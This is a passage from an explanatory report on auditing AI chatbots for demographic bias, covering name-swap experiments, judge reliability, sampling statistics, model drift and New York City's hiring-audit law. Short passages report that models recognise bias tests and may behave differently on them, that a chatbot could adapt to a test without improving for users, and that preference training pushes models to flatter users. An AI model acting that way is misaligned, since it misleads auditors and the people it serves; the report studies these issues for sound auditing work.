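| Reviewing a legal document | Less formal, more conversational | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Providing company information | More formal | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| Recommending restaurants | More emotive | 52.5% | 47.5% |

If names had no effect, every figure would be 50%. In 1,000 pairs of career replies, the reply to the woman would be friendlier 535 times and the reply to the man 465 times. No user could notice this from a single reply, and the percentages don't measure how much friendlier the replies were. The two results are compatible because a judge can give both replies the top score for politeness and still find one slightly warmer.

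The career replies also differed slightly in substance. Replies to men's names were the more detailed ones 51.7% of the time, and the ones with advice on long-term planning equally often. If women get more warmth and slightly less planning advice, the difference in advice is the one to fix.

The team corrected for the number of descriptions it tested, so its findings are unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4o's judgements of features such as simple language agreed only weakly with people's, so the findings on tone are less reliable than those on stereotypes.

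### How well the judge agreed with people

The team checked the stereotype ratings by showing paid participants about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison. Each pair was rated by 40 participants. In the table, "same direction" is how often the judge and the average participant agreed on the direction of a stereotype.

| Comparison | Correlation with people | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
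| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge is therefore fairly reliable on gender, but its ratings for Hispanic names are of little use. Using other companies' models as the judge did not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 405B did better on Hispanic names, with a correlation of 0.69, but agreed with people on the direction for Black names only 46% of the time. OpenAI reported fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, which could mean that race had less effect or that the judge missed more racial stereotypes.

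### Whether names are too narrow a cue

Vishal Mirza, who studies bias in AI at New York University, has objected that names are too narrow a cue and that relying on them could understate the rate of bias. His comments appeared in a 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article, which the Mexican magazine istmo (2025) reprinted in Spanish. The researchers accept much of this. They note that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and that changing only the name cannot reveal the effects of those differences. For example, if they had replayed the second tenant's message about late rent, every version would have contained "aint", whatever the name.

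They did run a small test of stated identities, with profiles such as "I'm a Muslim. I live in Canada" and a baseline that said only "I live in Canada". The profile that identified the user as a woman produced more harmful stereotypes than the other profiles, but fewer than women's names did. Tan and colleagues found the opposite for essay feedback, where explicit labels had more effect than names. An auditor therefore can't assume that one kind of cue is always stronger, or that a low rate of bias for names rules out a higher rate for other cues.

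### The effect of reinforcement learning

The team also compared four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, on 19 sets of requests. Harmful gender stereotypes became less frequent in all four models, falling overall to about a fifth of their earlier rate. The remaining share ranged from 8% of the earlier rate for GPT-4o mini to 37% for GPT-4 Turbo. Other late training steps may have contributed to the drop.

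One request was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini described this as a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was Melissa, and as something to do with chromosomes in genetic algorithms when the name was Anthony. For both names, the finished model answered that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This suggests that the improvement came partly because a model relies less on the user's name when it can answer the question.

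Training on human preferences could also have the opposite effect. In the article that istmo reprinted, Tyna Eloundou told *MIT Technology Review* that such training gives ChatGPT an incentive to please the user, so when it has only a name to go on, it may try to infer what that person would like. Some kinds of tailoring may therefore not have decreased, even though stereotypes did overall.

### Later results from OpenAI

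OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations and introduced a harder version with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. In this version, the user gives a name, the model responds, and the user makes a creative request such as "Write a fairy tale". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, a version that can browse websites and carry out tasks, did slightly better on this test than earlier models. OpenAI also included a first-person fairness evaluation in its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5.

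The harder requests provoke about ten times as much bias as ordinary ones, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. That is reasonable only if the ratio stays the same across models, which OpenAI would have to check by testing each new model on ordinary requests. The test covers gender stereotypes in creative writing, so it is weak evidence about how a model would answer a tenant.

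### Finding rare cases

At a rate of one in 1,000, a small test will usually find nothing. If p is the rate and n is the number of independent pairs, then:

chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in one of every 1,000 pairs, an audit of 30 pairs has only a 3% chance of finding a case. The chance rises to 26% with 300 pairs and 95% with about 3,000. For a problem that occurs at rate p, a 95% chance requires roughly 3 / p pairs. Likewise, an auditor who finds no cases in 3,000 pairs can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

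| Rate | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of one case | Expected cases in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1,000 |

A rate that hardly any audit would detect can still affect many people. At 0.1%, ten million conversations would contain about 10,000 cases, and the 26,000 questions in the two GOV.UK Chat pilots would contain about 26. OpenAI's figure needs adjusting, though, because ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats. A 0.1% effect of names would therefore produce about 1,500 cases in ten million ordinary chats.

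Rates for other kinds of bias can be even lower. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed political bias, according to The Decoder. At that rate, an outsider would need to check about 30,000 replies for a good chance of finding one example.

An auditor has to show that stereotyped pairs outnumber reversed ones, so finding one case is not enough. For GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes. At OpenAI's overall rate, about 8,000 pairs would contain an average of nine stereotypes and one reversal. If names had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

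The judge's mistakes matter more when real cases are rare. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless pair in 200, then in 100,000 pairs it will report about 500 false cases along with 100 real ones, so reading only the flagged pairs would be very misleading. Subtracting the reversals cancels these errors on average if the judge makes them equally often in both directions.

An auditor needs far fewer pairs to detect differences in tone if those differences are as common as they were in OpenAI's career replies. Around 1,600 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 53.5% to 46.5% split. A city could therefore measure a slight, widespread difference in warmth with a sample too small to find a rare insult.

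### What conversation logs can show

From a log of real conversations, auditors can see what people ask, how they word it and how often the chatbot replies in a certain way, and they can find problems that nobody thought to test. In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI says that measurements on live conversations show how common a risk is and how users' behaviour changes, while its prepared tests concentrate on difficult conversations close to the worst case. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content from a sample that resembled real traffic, with identifying details removed. A city could use the same method to estimate how often its chatbot reproaches users.

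Logs are much less useful for comparing groups, because different groups ask different questions. Suppose the housing chatbot reproaches 10% of people who ask about late rent and 1% of people who ask about anything else, whatever their age. If 40% of younger tenants' questions and 10% of older tenants' questions concern late rent, the overall rates are:

younger tenants: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

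older tenants: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

Younger tenants get more than twice as many reproaches, although the chatbot treats both ages identically on every topic. Comparing people who asked about the same topic would remove this gap, but not differences in wording or in the tenants' circumstances. It could also hide the burden on younger tenants, who still get more reproaches. The city should fix the replies about late rent in any case.

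Conversely, a chatbot could be colder to older tenants on every topic and still have equal overall rates if older tenants mostly asked about topics that bring friendly replies.

Replaying logged requests under different names, as OpenAI did, solves part of this problem. The auditor submits each request under every name, so topics can't differ between the groups, and the topics still come from real users. But the requests keep their original wording and any cues it contains. To study dialect, the auditor would have to rewrite them, and would face the same difficulties with meaning and realism as in any other dialect experiment.

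### Finding out which groups users belong to

A chatbot's logs seldom record the user's race, age or first language. Software can guess these from names or writing style, but the city would then be creating sensitive records about people who never agreed to it, and the law may forbid that. Wrong guesses also distort the comparison. Let a and b be the shares of correct labels among the users whom the software places in each group. If the errors are unrelated to how the chatbot treats people, then:

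observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Suppose the chatbot reproaches people who learned English as adults five percentage points more often than native speakers. If 80% of the people labeled as adult learners and 90% of those labeled as native speakers are labeled correctly, the gap measured in the logs will be only 3.5 points.

The software's errors in labeling users by name may be related to how the chatbot treats those users. If the chatbot reacts to names, people with the most distinctive names get the most different treatment, and the software also labels them most reliably. The logs could then exaggerate the gap for the group as a whole. Inferring a group from dialect is worse, because the auditor would be sorting users by the feature that may have changed the reply.

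The alternatives each have their own weaknesses:

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | The user's own account of group and treatment | Few people answer, and they may be unusual |
| Area-level data | No personal question about group | Areas are mixed and differ in many other ways |
| Complaints | Faults that nobody expected | Many people never complain |

A voluntary survey is the best way to learn how users felt about a reply, but it can miss rare problems. If 5% of people answer after 100,000 conversations and a group makes up a tenth of respondents, the city gets 500 answers from that group. A problem that affects one in 1,000 of the group's members would probably not appear in those answers. Users who leave angry may also never reach the survey.

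With area-level data, the city compares districts instead of individuals. Suppose 60% of users in one district and 20% in another learned English as adults. A five-point difference in reproaches between the language groups would then produce only a two-point difference between the districts:

(0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2 points

A slower benefit office in one district could easily produce a gap of the same size. The comparison also requires users' postcodes, which the chatbot may have no other reason to collect.

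Complaints don't reliably show how often a problem occurs, because the city doesn't know how many people had the same experience and didn't complain. A tenant also can't know that somebody else got a kinder reply. But complaints are a good source of test questions. If three tenants object to the sentence about responsibility for rent, the auditor can build counterfactual pairs around late payments and find out who gets that sentence.

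For most public services, these sources are best used to decide what to test. In a controlled test, the auditor assigns the cues, so nobody has to record a real user's race or language.

### What members of the public notice

Outsiders without access to logs can ask members of the public to look for problems. Alexander, Li and colleagues did this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), a study of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. They had GPT-5.4 play invented people from groups that differed in race, gender identity or political views, with 20 people per group. The model chose between two actions in everyday situations. The researchers collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

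In 20 of these, the characters chose between a formal and an informal way of contacting someone, such as reserving a childcare place through a website or by text message. The Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the White, Black and Asian characters. A real agent that made such assumptions about its user might phone an office instead of applying online, which could leave the user without the written record needed for an appeal.

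The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, and when a situation showed no significant gap, they could generate a new situation up to three times. Even if the model had no bias, as many as 150 combinations might have shown a significant gap by chance, so chance could explain some of the 506 cases but not most of them.

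The team repeated 306 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices fell in the same order in over 92% of cases for each model. These results are not fully independent, because all three models played the same characters. If the characters in one group happened to be unusually shy, every model would probably make that group look shy.

The researchers then showed pairs of these 306 cases to 500 American adults and asked which deserved priority for review. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than by chance. But across all 8,010 comparisons, 70 cases stood out as higher or lower priorities, compared with about 17 when the team shuffled the answers. Participants gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every member of a group made the same choice. The size of the gap affected priority only for political views.

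Some participants accepted a stereotype because they believed it. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority overall, even though in many of them every non-binary character made the same choice.

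A city could similarly show its chatbot's replies to a panel of tenants, who might recognise a reproach that city staff had overlooked. The auditor should investigate a well-explained objection even if most of the panel disagrees, because a majority may find a familiar insult normal. Participants in Alexander and colleagues' study judged characters played by a model, so their answers do not show how users would react to replies addressed to themselves.

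### Developer interfaces and public websites

Outside auditors often send their questions through a developer interface, which lets a program use a model directly. They can collect thousands of replies this way, but the public website may add its own system prompt, filters, memory and search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company runs its main safety tests on the model without the product's safeguards. This is a sensible way to examine the model, but it doesn't show what users will receive.

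An outside test of the model alone can be hard to interpret. Suppose a tenants' group sends questions about late rent to the model behind a city's housing chatbot through the provider's developer interface, and finds a reproach in 10% of replies to informal messages. The city could object that the test left out the city's instructions, filters and search, and the group couldn't tell from its results how often tenants see such a reproach.

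The city might instruct the chatbot to be sympathetic, which could remove a reproach that the model produces on its own. Its instructions could also make reproaches more common, for example if the chatbot has to remind tenants of their obligations.

An auditor can check whether the developer interface gives similar results to the public website by sending the same counterfactual pairs through both on the same day, several times each. If the gap between groups is about the same, the developer interface is a reasonable substitute for that kind of request. If the gap differs, the website result describes users' experience. Auditors who have to type questions into the website by hand may manage only a few hundred, which is enough to find a reproach that appears in one reply in ten, but they will probably miss one that appears in one reply in 1,000.

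## What happens when the same audit is repeated

A chatbot can change from one day to the next, so audit results that people still rely on months later may be out of date. A few researchers have run identical tests on different dates to measure how much the results change.

### Early evidence of change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The tone of its refusals also became curt. In one example, a paragraph of reasons shrank to "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that". The team did not compare groups of users.

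On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. To estimate how much of that change was random, the team also ran each version twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers changed.

Some of the apparent changes came from the method of measurement. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed an online test fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed. A repeated audit of tone could go wrong in the same way if a new version used more bullet points, which distort readability scores.

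*ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions daily or monthly. Most of the shifts it recorded on common benchmarks were small (below 5%), according to Chen and colleagues.

### One audit on three dates

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same bias audit over 13 months. Models acted as venture capitalists who read a start-up's pitch, decided whether to invest and named an amount. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names suggested women and men of six origins. Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

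36 names × 6 universities × 25 repetitions = 5,400 calls per model

Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, in October 2026, Facchini tested six models again with the original pitch and five new pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls. The prompt files from the two September tests are identical, so the prompts cannot explain any change in results between them.

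Of the four original models, only a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 could still be tested in the same way. OpenAI still served it under the same name. Google and Mistral had retired their models. Together AI, the hosting company through which Facchini had accessed DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the service the audit used.

The table gives the effect sizes (d) for six of the nine effects that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1. A positive number means more money for the group named first. The last column gives the p-value for the change over the year, calculated at the level of founder names and corrected for testing nine effects.

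| Comparison | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.585 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.000 |
| French and White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.131 |
| Roma and White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.000 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.312 |
| UK and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.609 |

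GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. The advantage for French names disappeared. None of the nine changes is significant on its own after correction, but a joint test of whether all nine together are larger than chance would produce gives p = 0.005. Both results can be right because several modest shifts can add up to a clear one.

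The joint result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Facchini tested the single effects with a resampling method designed for small numbers of names, but the joint p-value appears to come from a standard formula. That formula tends to exaggerate significance when there are few names, and each origin here has only six. For elite education, Facchini reports that the change over the year was about ten times the change over the following five weeks. But the five-week change was only about 0.01, so a slightly different value would have altered the ratio a lot. The evidence about size is firmer, because an equivalence test rules out a change of 0.2 or more in the elite effect. GPT-4.1's pattern of bias probably did change over the year, though its largest bias changed only modestly.

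The cause is also unknown. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it serves a model under the same name, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Adding a safety filter would be version drift, and quietly serving a different model would be product drift. An auditor cannot tell from the replies alone which happened. The 2025 records also did not include the name of the model that answered, so the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 comes from the program that sent the requests.

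### When the bias moves to another part of the decision

Facchini also compared each original model with its provider's replacement. The overall pattern changed significantly in all four pairs, and most in the DeepSeek pair.

| Advantage for elite universities | DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting any money | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Amount, among founders who got money | €30,435 | €9,403 |
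| Average amount, counting refusals as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

The newer model's overall gap in favour of elite founders was more than double the older model's, and most of it came from funding them more often. The gap in the sums awarded had shrunk by more than two thirds, so an auditor who looked only at those sums would have reported a decrease in bias. A housing chatbot could change in a similar way. If a new version stopped reproaching informal writers but refused more of their questions, an auditor who scored only the tone of its answers would record an improvement.

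Mistral's models are a warning about effect sizes. The elite effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51 between the old model and the new one, although the gap in money fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The new model's offers varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000:

24,084 / 106,000 ≈ 0.23

19,691 / 39,000 ≈ 0.50

If a chatbot's replies become more uniform in warmth between audits, the effect size could grow even as the difference in warmth between groups shrinks, because effect size is the difference divided by the spread. Reporting the difference in the warmth scale's own units is therefore even more important in repeated audits than in single ones.

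The old and new models from Google, DeepSeek and Mistral were tested a year apart, so the comparison mixes the effect of replacing the model with anything else that changed in that year. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day. The newer one had a larger elite gap (€24,987 against €12,966), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction.

### Changes within five weeks

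Five models kept the same name from September to October 2026. Three of them, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Large, showed no change that remained statistically significant after correction.

Claude Fable 5.1 did change. Its elite gap nearly doubled, from €36,709 to €71,130, and its preference for women also grew. This may be partly because the share of its replies that offered exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Facchini had not altered the program or its settings, but ran the test only once on each date and so cannot say whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

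GPT-5.6 Sol's elite effect halved over the five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had also risen within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, so the overall drop may not be drift. Neither change was significant after correction, and Facchini reads them as a sign that the model is unstable. An auditor who ran one test a year could easily mistake such a swing for progress.

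The sixth case was publicly documented product drift. On October 8, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it announced the change in a log on its website. In Facchini's tests, the elite effect was 0.41 for the older model and 0.61 for the newer one.

### Whether a bias outlasts the evidence for it

Facchini's central argument is that a bias can outlast the evidence for it. Models from five providers favoured elite founders in all 16 runs with the original pitch. Tests with six pitches gave the same result in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias seems common to this class of models, perhaps because they learned from similar records of what investors did. But an audit measures one model on one date. When the provider changes that model, the audit no longer describes what customers are using,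 even if the new model is biased in the same direction.

How long an audit applies to the model in use depends on who controls the model. A city that rents a model from a provider cannot stop the provider from changing it. If the city runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it decides when to replace the model, and the audit applies until then.

The claim that audit evidence goes out of date is well supported for retired models and plausible for the rest. The claim that bias persists is harder to generalise. Facchini looked for a test case in which the bias was large and present across models, so finding it everywhere is weak evidence of how common such biases are. A preference for elite universities may also persist more easily than a preference by race or sex, because education is not a protected characteristic and developers have less reason to train the preference away.

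In one audit of hiring decisions, some newer models showed the opposite bias to an older one. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured men. Only one model represents 2023, so the timing of the reversal is uncertain. A company that switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini and corrected for the old bias would have adjusted in the wrong direction. *When LLMs Imagine People*, a 2026 audit of invented characters, followed five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and also found no steady trend,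 as some biases rebounded in the later models.

Facchini acknowledges that the theory and most of the hypotheses took their present form after the September 2025 and September 2026 results were in, so those results fit the theory but do not test it independently. The tests with new pitches are stronger in this respect because Facchini wrote down the expected direction before collecting the data.

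In those tests, the elite effect also varied between pitches, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 within each model except GPT-5.6 Sol. By comparison, GPT-4.1's effect had shrunk by only about a fifth over a year. Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order, so some of the variation between pitches may reflect the time of the test. But an auditor who swapped one pitch for another between audits could produce a larger apparent change than the provider had caused.

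### How much warning providers give

Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents of five providers and Together AI to find out what warning a customer can expect. One person did the coding with help from a language model, so there is no check on whether another reader would have coded the passages the same way.

| Provider or host | Stated notice before retiring an established model | Notice given for an audited model |
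|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only the removal date is on record |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The promises appear in documentation that providers can edit, and the standard contracts guarantee neither a stable model nor advance notice of changes to a particular model. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

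A notice period has to leave enough time to test the replacement before the switch. Three months may be ample for a city that has its questions and scoring ready, but two or three weeks would be tight, and three days would be useless. Facchini objects that no notice period is as long as the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool, but notice does not have to last as long as an audit stays valid.

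Version drift is the harder problem because the changes are usually undated. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that a fixed version will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. A change to any of these could affect how a chatbot addresses a tenant.

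Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the most likely first words of its reply. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in open-weight models served by hosting companies, and none in OpenAI's 19 services.

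That last result is somewhat reassuring about fixed versions, but the monitoring ended in December 2025 and overlaps with only the first few months of Facchini's year. The method is also of limited use for auditing tone, because only 23% of the services the team could reach through one large gateway supply the probabilities. A shift in those probabilities shows that something changed, but not whether replies became colder.

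### Fixed questions and fresh ones

An auditor who repeats a test can reuse the old questions or write new ones. If the questions stay the same, any change in the results must come from the model, the rest of the service or chance. But if the questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the chatbot may then show less bias on the test than in ordinary use.

*GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building its questions from current news. The system combines a new BBC or Reuters story with 42 stated identities and seven requests, such as "I am Y. How should I feel after reading article X?" Each story produces 294 prompts. The system then measures how far the replies to different identities diverge in wording and sentiment. The team tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four batches of news.

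Fresh stories make memorised answers less useful, but a developer could still train a model for the test. The team has released the identities and the seven requests, which stay the same from batch to batch, so a model could be taught to respond uniformly to "I am Y" whatever the story.

The greater cost is in comparison over time. Replies diverged more when the story bore on people's identity, as news about immigration or health care does (an average score of 0.058), than when it did not, as with sport or weather (0.039). Suppose a quarter of the stories in one batch and three quarters in the next are of the first kind. The average score would then rise without any change in the model:

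first batch: 0.25 × 0.058 + 0.75 × 0.039 ≈ 0.044

second batch: 0.75 × 0.058 + 0.25 × 0.039 ≈ 0.053

The average for Google's models fell from 0.070 in the first batch to 0.051 in the third. The news also changed, so the fall cannot be attributed to the models.

Fixed questions also make a test more sensitive. Let c be the change in a gap that the auditor wants to detect, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between a question's gap in the first audit and its gap in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold, the number of pairs needed in each audit is roughly:

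n = 2 × (1 − r) × 2.8² / c²

An auditor needs about 1,570 pairs in each audit to detect a change of 0.1 if all the questions are new, since r, the correlation between the two audits' results, is then zero. If the questions stay the same and r is 0.5, half as many pairs are enough. This reduction depends on each question giving fairly steady results, so it helps to average several replies to each one.

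New questions can introduce errors. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reworded the instructions in a hiring test and seemed to find that this lowered Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The drop appeared because their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications in the reworded part. When they compared like with like, the effect was −0.01. An auditor who renews a test should check that every group still gets every question.

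Changing the type of test is even riskier. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten bias tests on the same ten models. In one test of social class, models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but in another, which asked them to invent characters, they leaned mildly toward the usual stereotypes. A city that switched from one of these tests to the other could wrongly report that the bias had reversed.

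A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request had been for, the models described 89% of the side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as tests of bias or fairness, but none of the applications they had seen one at a time. A chatbot audit should therefore be hard to spot, even with fixed questions, if it sends each message in a separate conversation and the messages look like ones tenants would write.

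A city can get most of the benefits of both approaches by writing a large bank of questions at the start and dividing it at random, so that the parts should be about equally difficult. It would use one part in every audit and keep the others secret, opening a new part each time. Suppose that in the first audit the chatbot reproaches informal writers six percentage points more often. If a year later the gap is two points on the repeated questions but still six on the newly opened ones, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the chatbot has probably adapted to the test without improving for tenants. Some questions will still become outdated as benefit rules change, so the city would have to drop them from both years' results and add questions about the new rules.

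### What a repeated audit of tone would need

The tone of chatbots changes between versions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores the friendliness of OpenAI's chat models relative to GPT-4o, which is set at zero. GPT-5 scores 0.26, GPT-5.1 scores −0.18 and GPT-5.3 scores 0.14. These are averages for all users, so a version could become friendlier overall but no friendlier to one group.

ChatGPT-5's tone may also have changed while its name stayed the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of the model through the developer interface in August and October 2025, and the balance between flattering users and challenging them had reversed. Different teams ran the tests, which could explain some of the change. But GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, so a general difference in method is unlikely to explain all of it. This comparison did not separate users by demographic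 group either.

Haque and colleagues compared identities, but their sentiment scores were mostly noise. The average score was 0.513 when the stated identity varied and 0.492 when they repeated a prompt with the same identity. Identity could have contributed at most the difference of 0.021, and nobody read the replies to check whether that difference meant worse treatment.

To show for tone what Facchini showed for investments, an auditor would need to send the same counterfactual pairs to the same chatbot on at least two dates and score the free-text replies for each group. Around each date, the auditor should run the whole test several times over a few days, because one run isn't enough to tell drift from the kind of swing seen in GPT-5.6 Sol. To claim that some bias in tone persists across a class of models, the auditor would need to run the same test on several providers' models and their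 successors. The gaps are also likely to be much smaller than the elite effect, and detecting a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 takes hundreds of pairs even with fixed questions and steady replies.

The scoring can also drift, because the LLM judge is usually a rented model too. If its provider updates it between audits, an unchanged chatbot may appear warmer or colder. The auditor should keep the full text of every reply, not just its score, and at each new audit have one version of the judge score the old and new replies together, in mixed order and without dates. Old replies can be rescored this way even years later, when the chatbot that wrote them and the original judge may no longer be available.

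## What legally required bias audits have achieved

Most of the audits described so far came from researchers or from a company studying its own product. In July 2023, New York City began requiring bias audits of software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The law has produced the fullest record of what happens when such audits are legally required, though it does not cover chatbots that answer the public's questions.

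### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and the detailed rules in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) took effect on July 5, 2023.

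The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

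Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law and may keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

### How many employers complied

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

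An employer that has published no report may still be acting legally. It may not use a tool that scores candidates, or it may have decided that its tool falls outside the law because a recruiter gives other factors more weight than the score. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and no outsider can check how much weight each gives the score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell which of the employers without a report are breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

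Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law depended on complaints, but job seekers can't complain about software if they don't know it scored their applications. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the system "ineffective" after reviewing two years of work by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential problems when they checked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already reviewed, finding only one.

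DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients. The compliance figures therefore show how the law worked under weak enforcement. Stricter enforcement might produce more audits, but it would not by itself make them more informative.

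The same agency has proposed rules for AI chatbots. Its main consumer law covers the sale, rental and loan of consumer goods and services, so rules made under that law would probably not apply to a chatbot that a city runs for benefit claimants. Oversight of the city's own systems is looser. A separate state audit found that city agencies did not have to assess risks and that the city relied on them to report which AI tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

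### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two results are closer than they look, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all their combinations can report 23 ratios. If each had the chance of falling below 0.8 that Wright and colleagues observed, and the ratios were independent, then:

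chance of at least one low ratio = 1 − (1 − 9/386)²³ ≈ 42%

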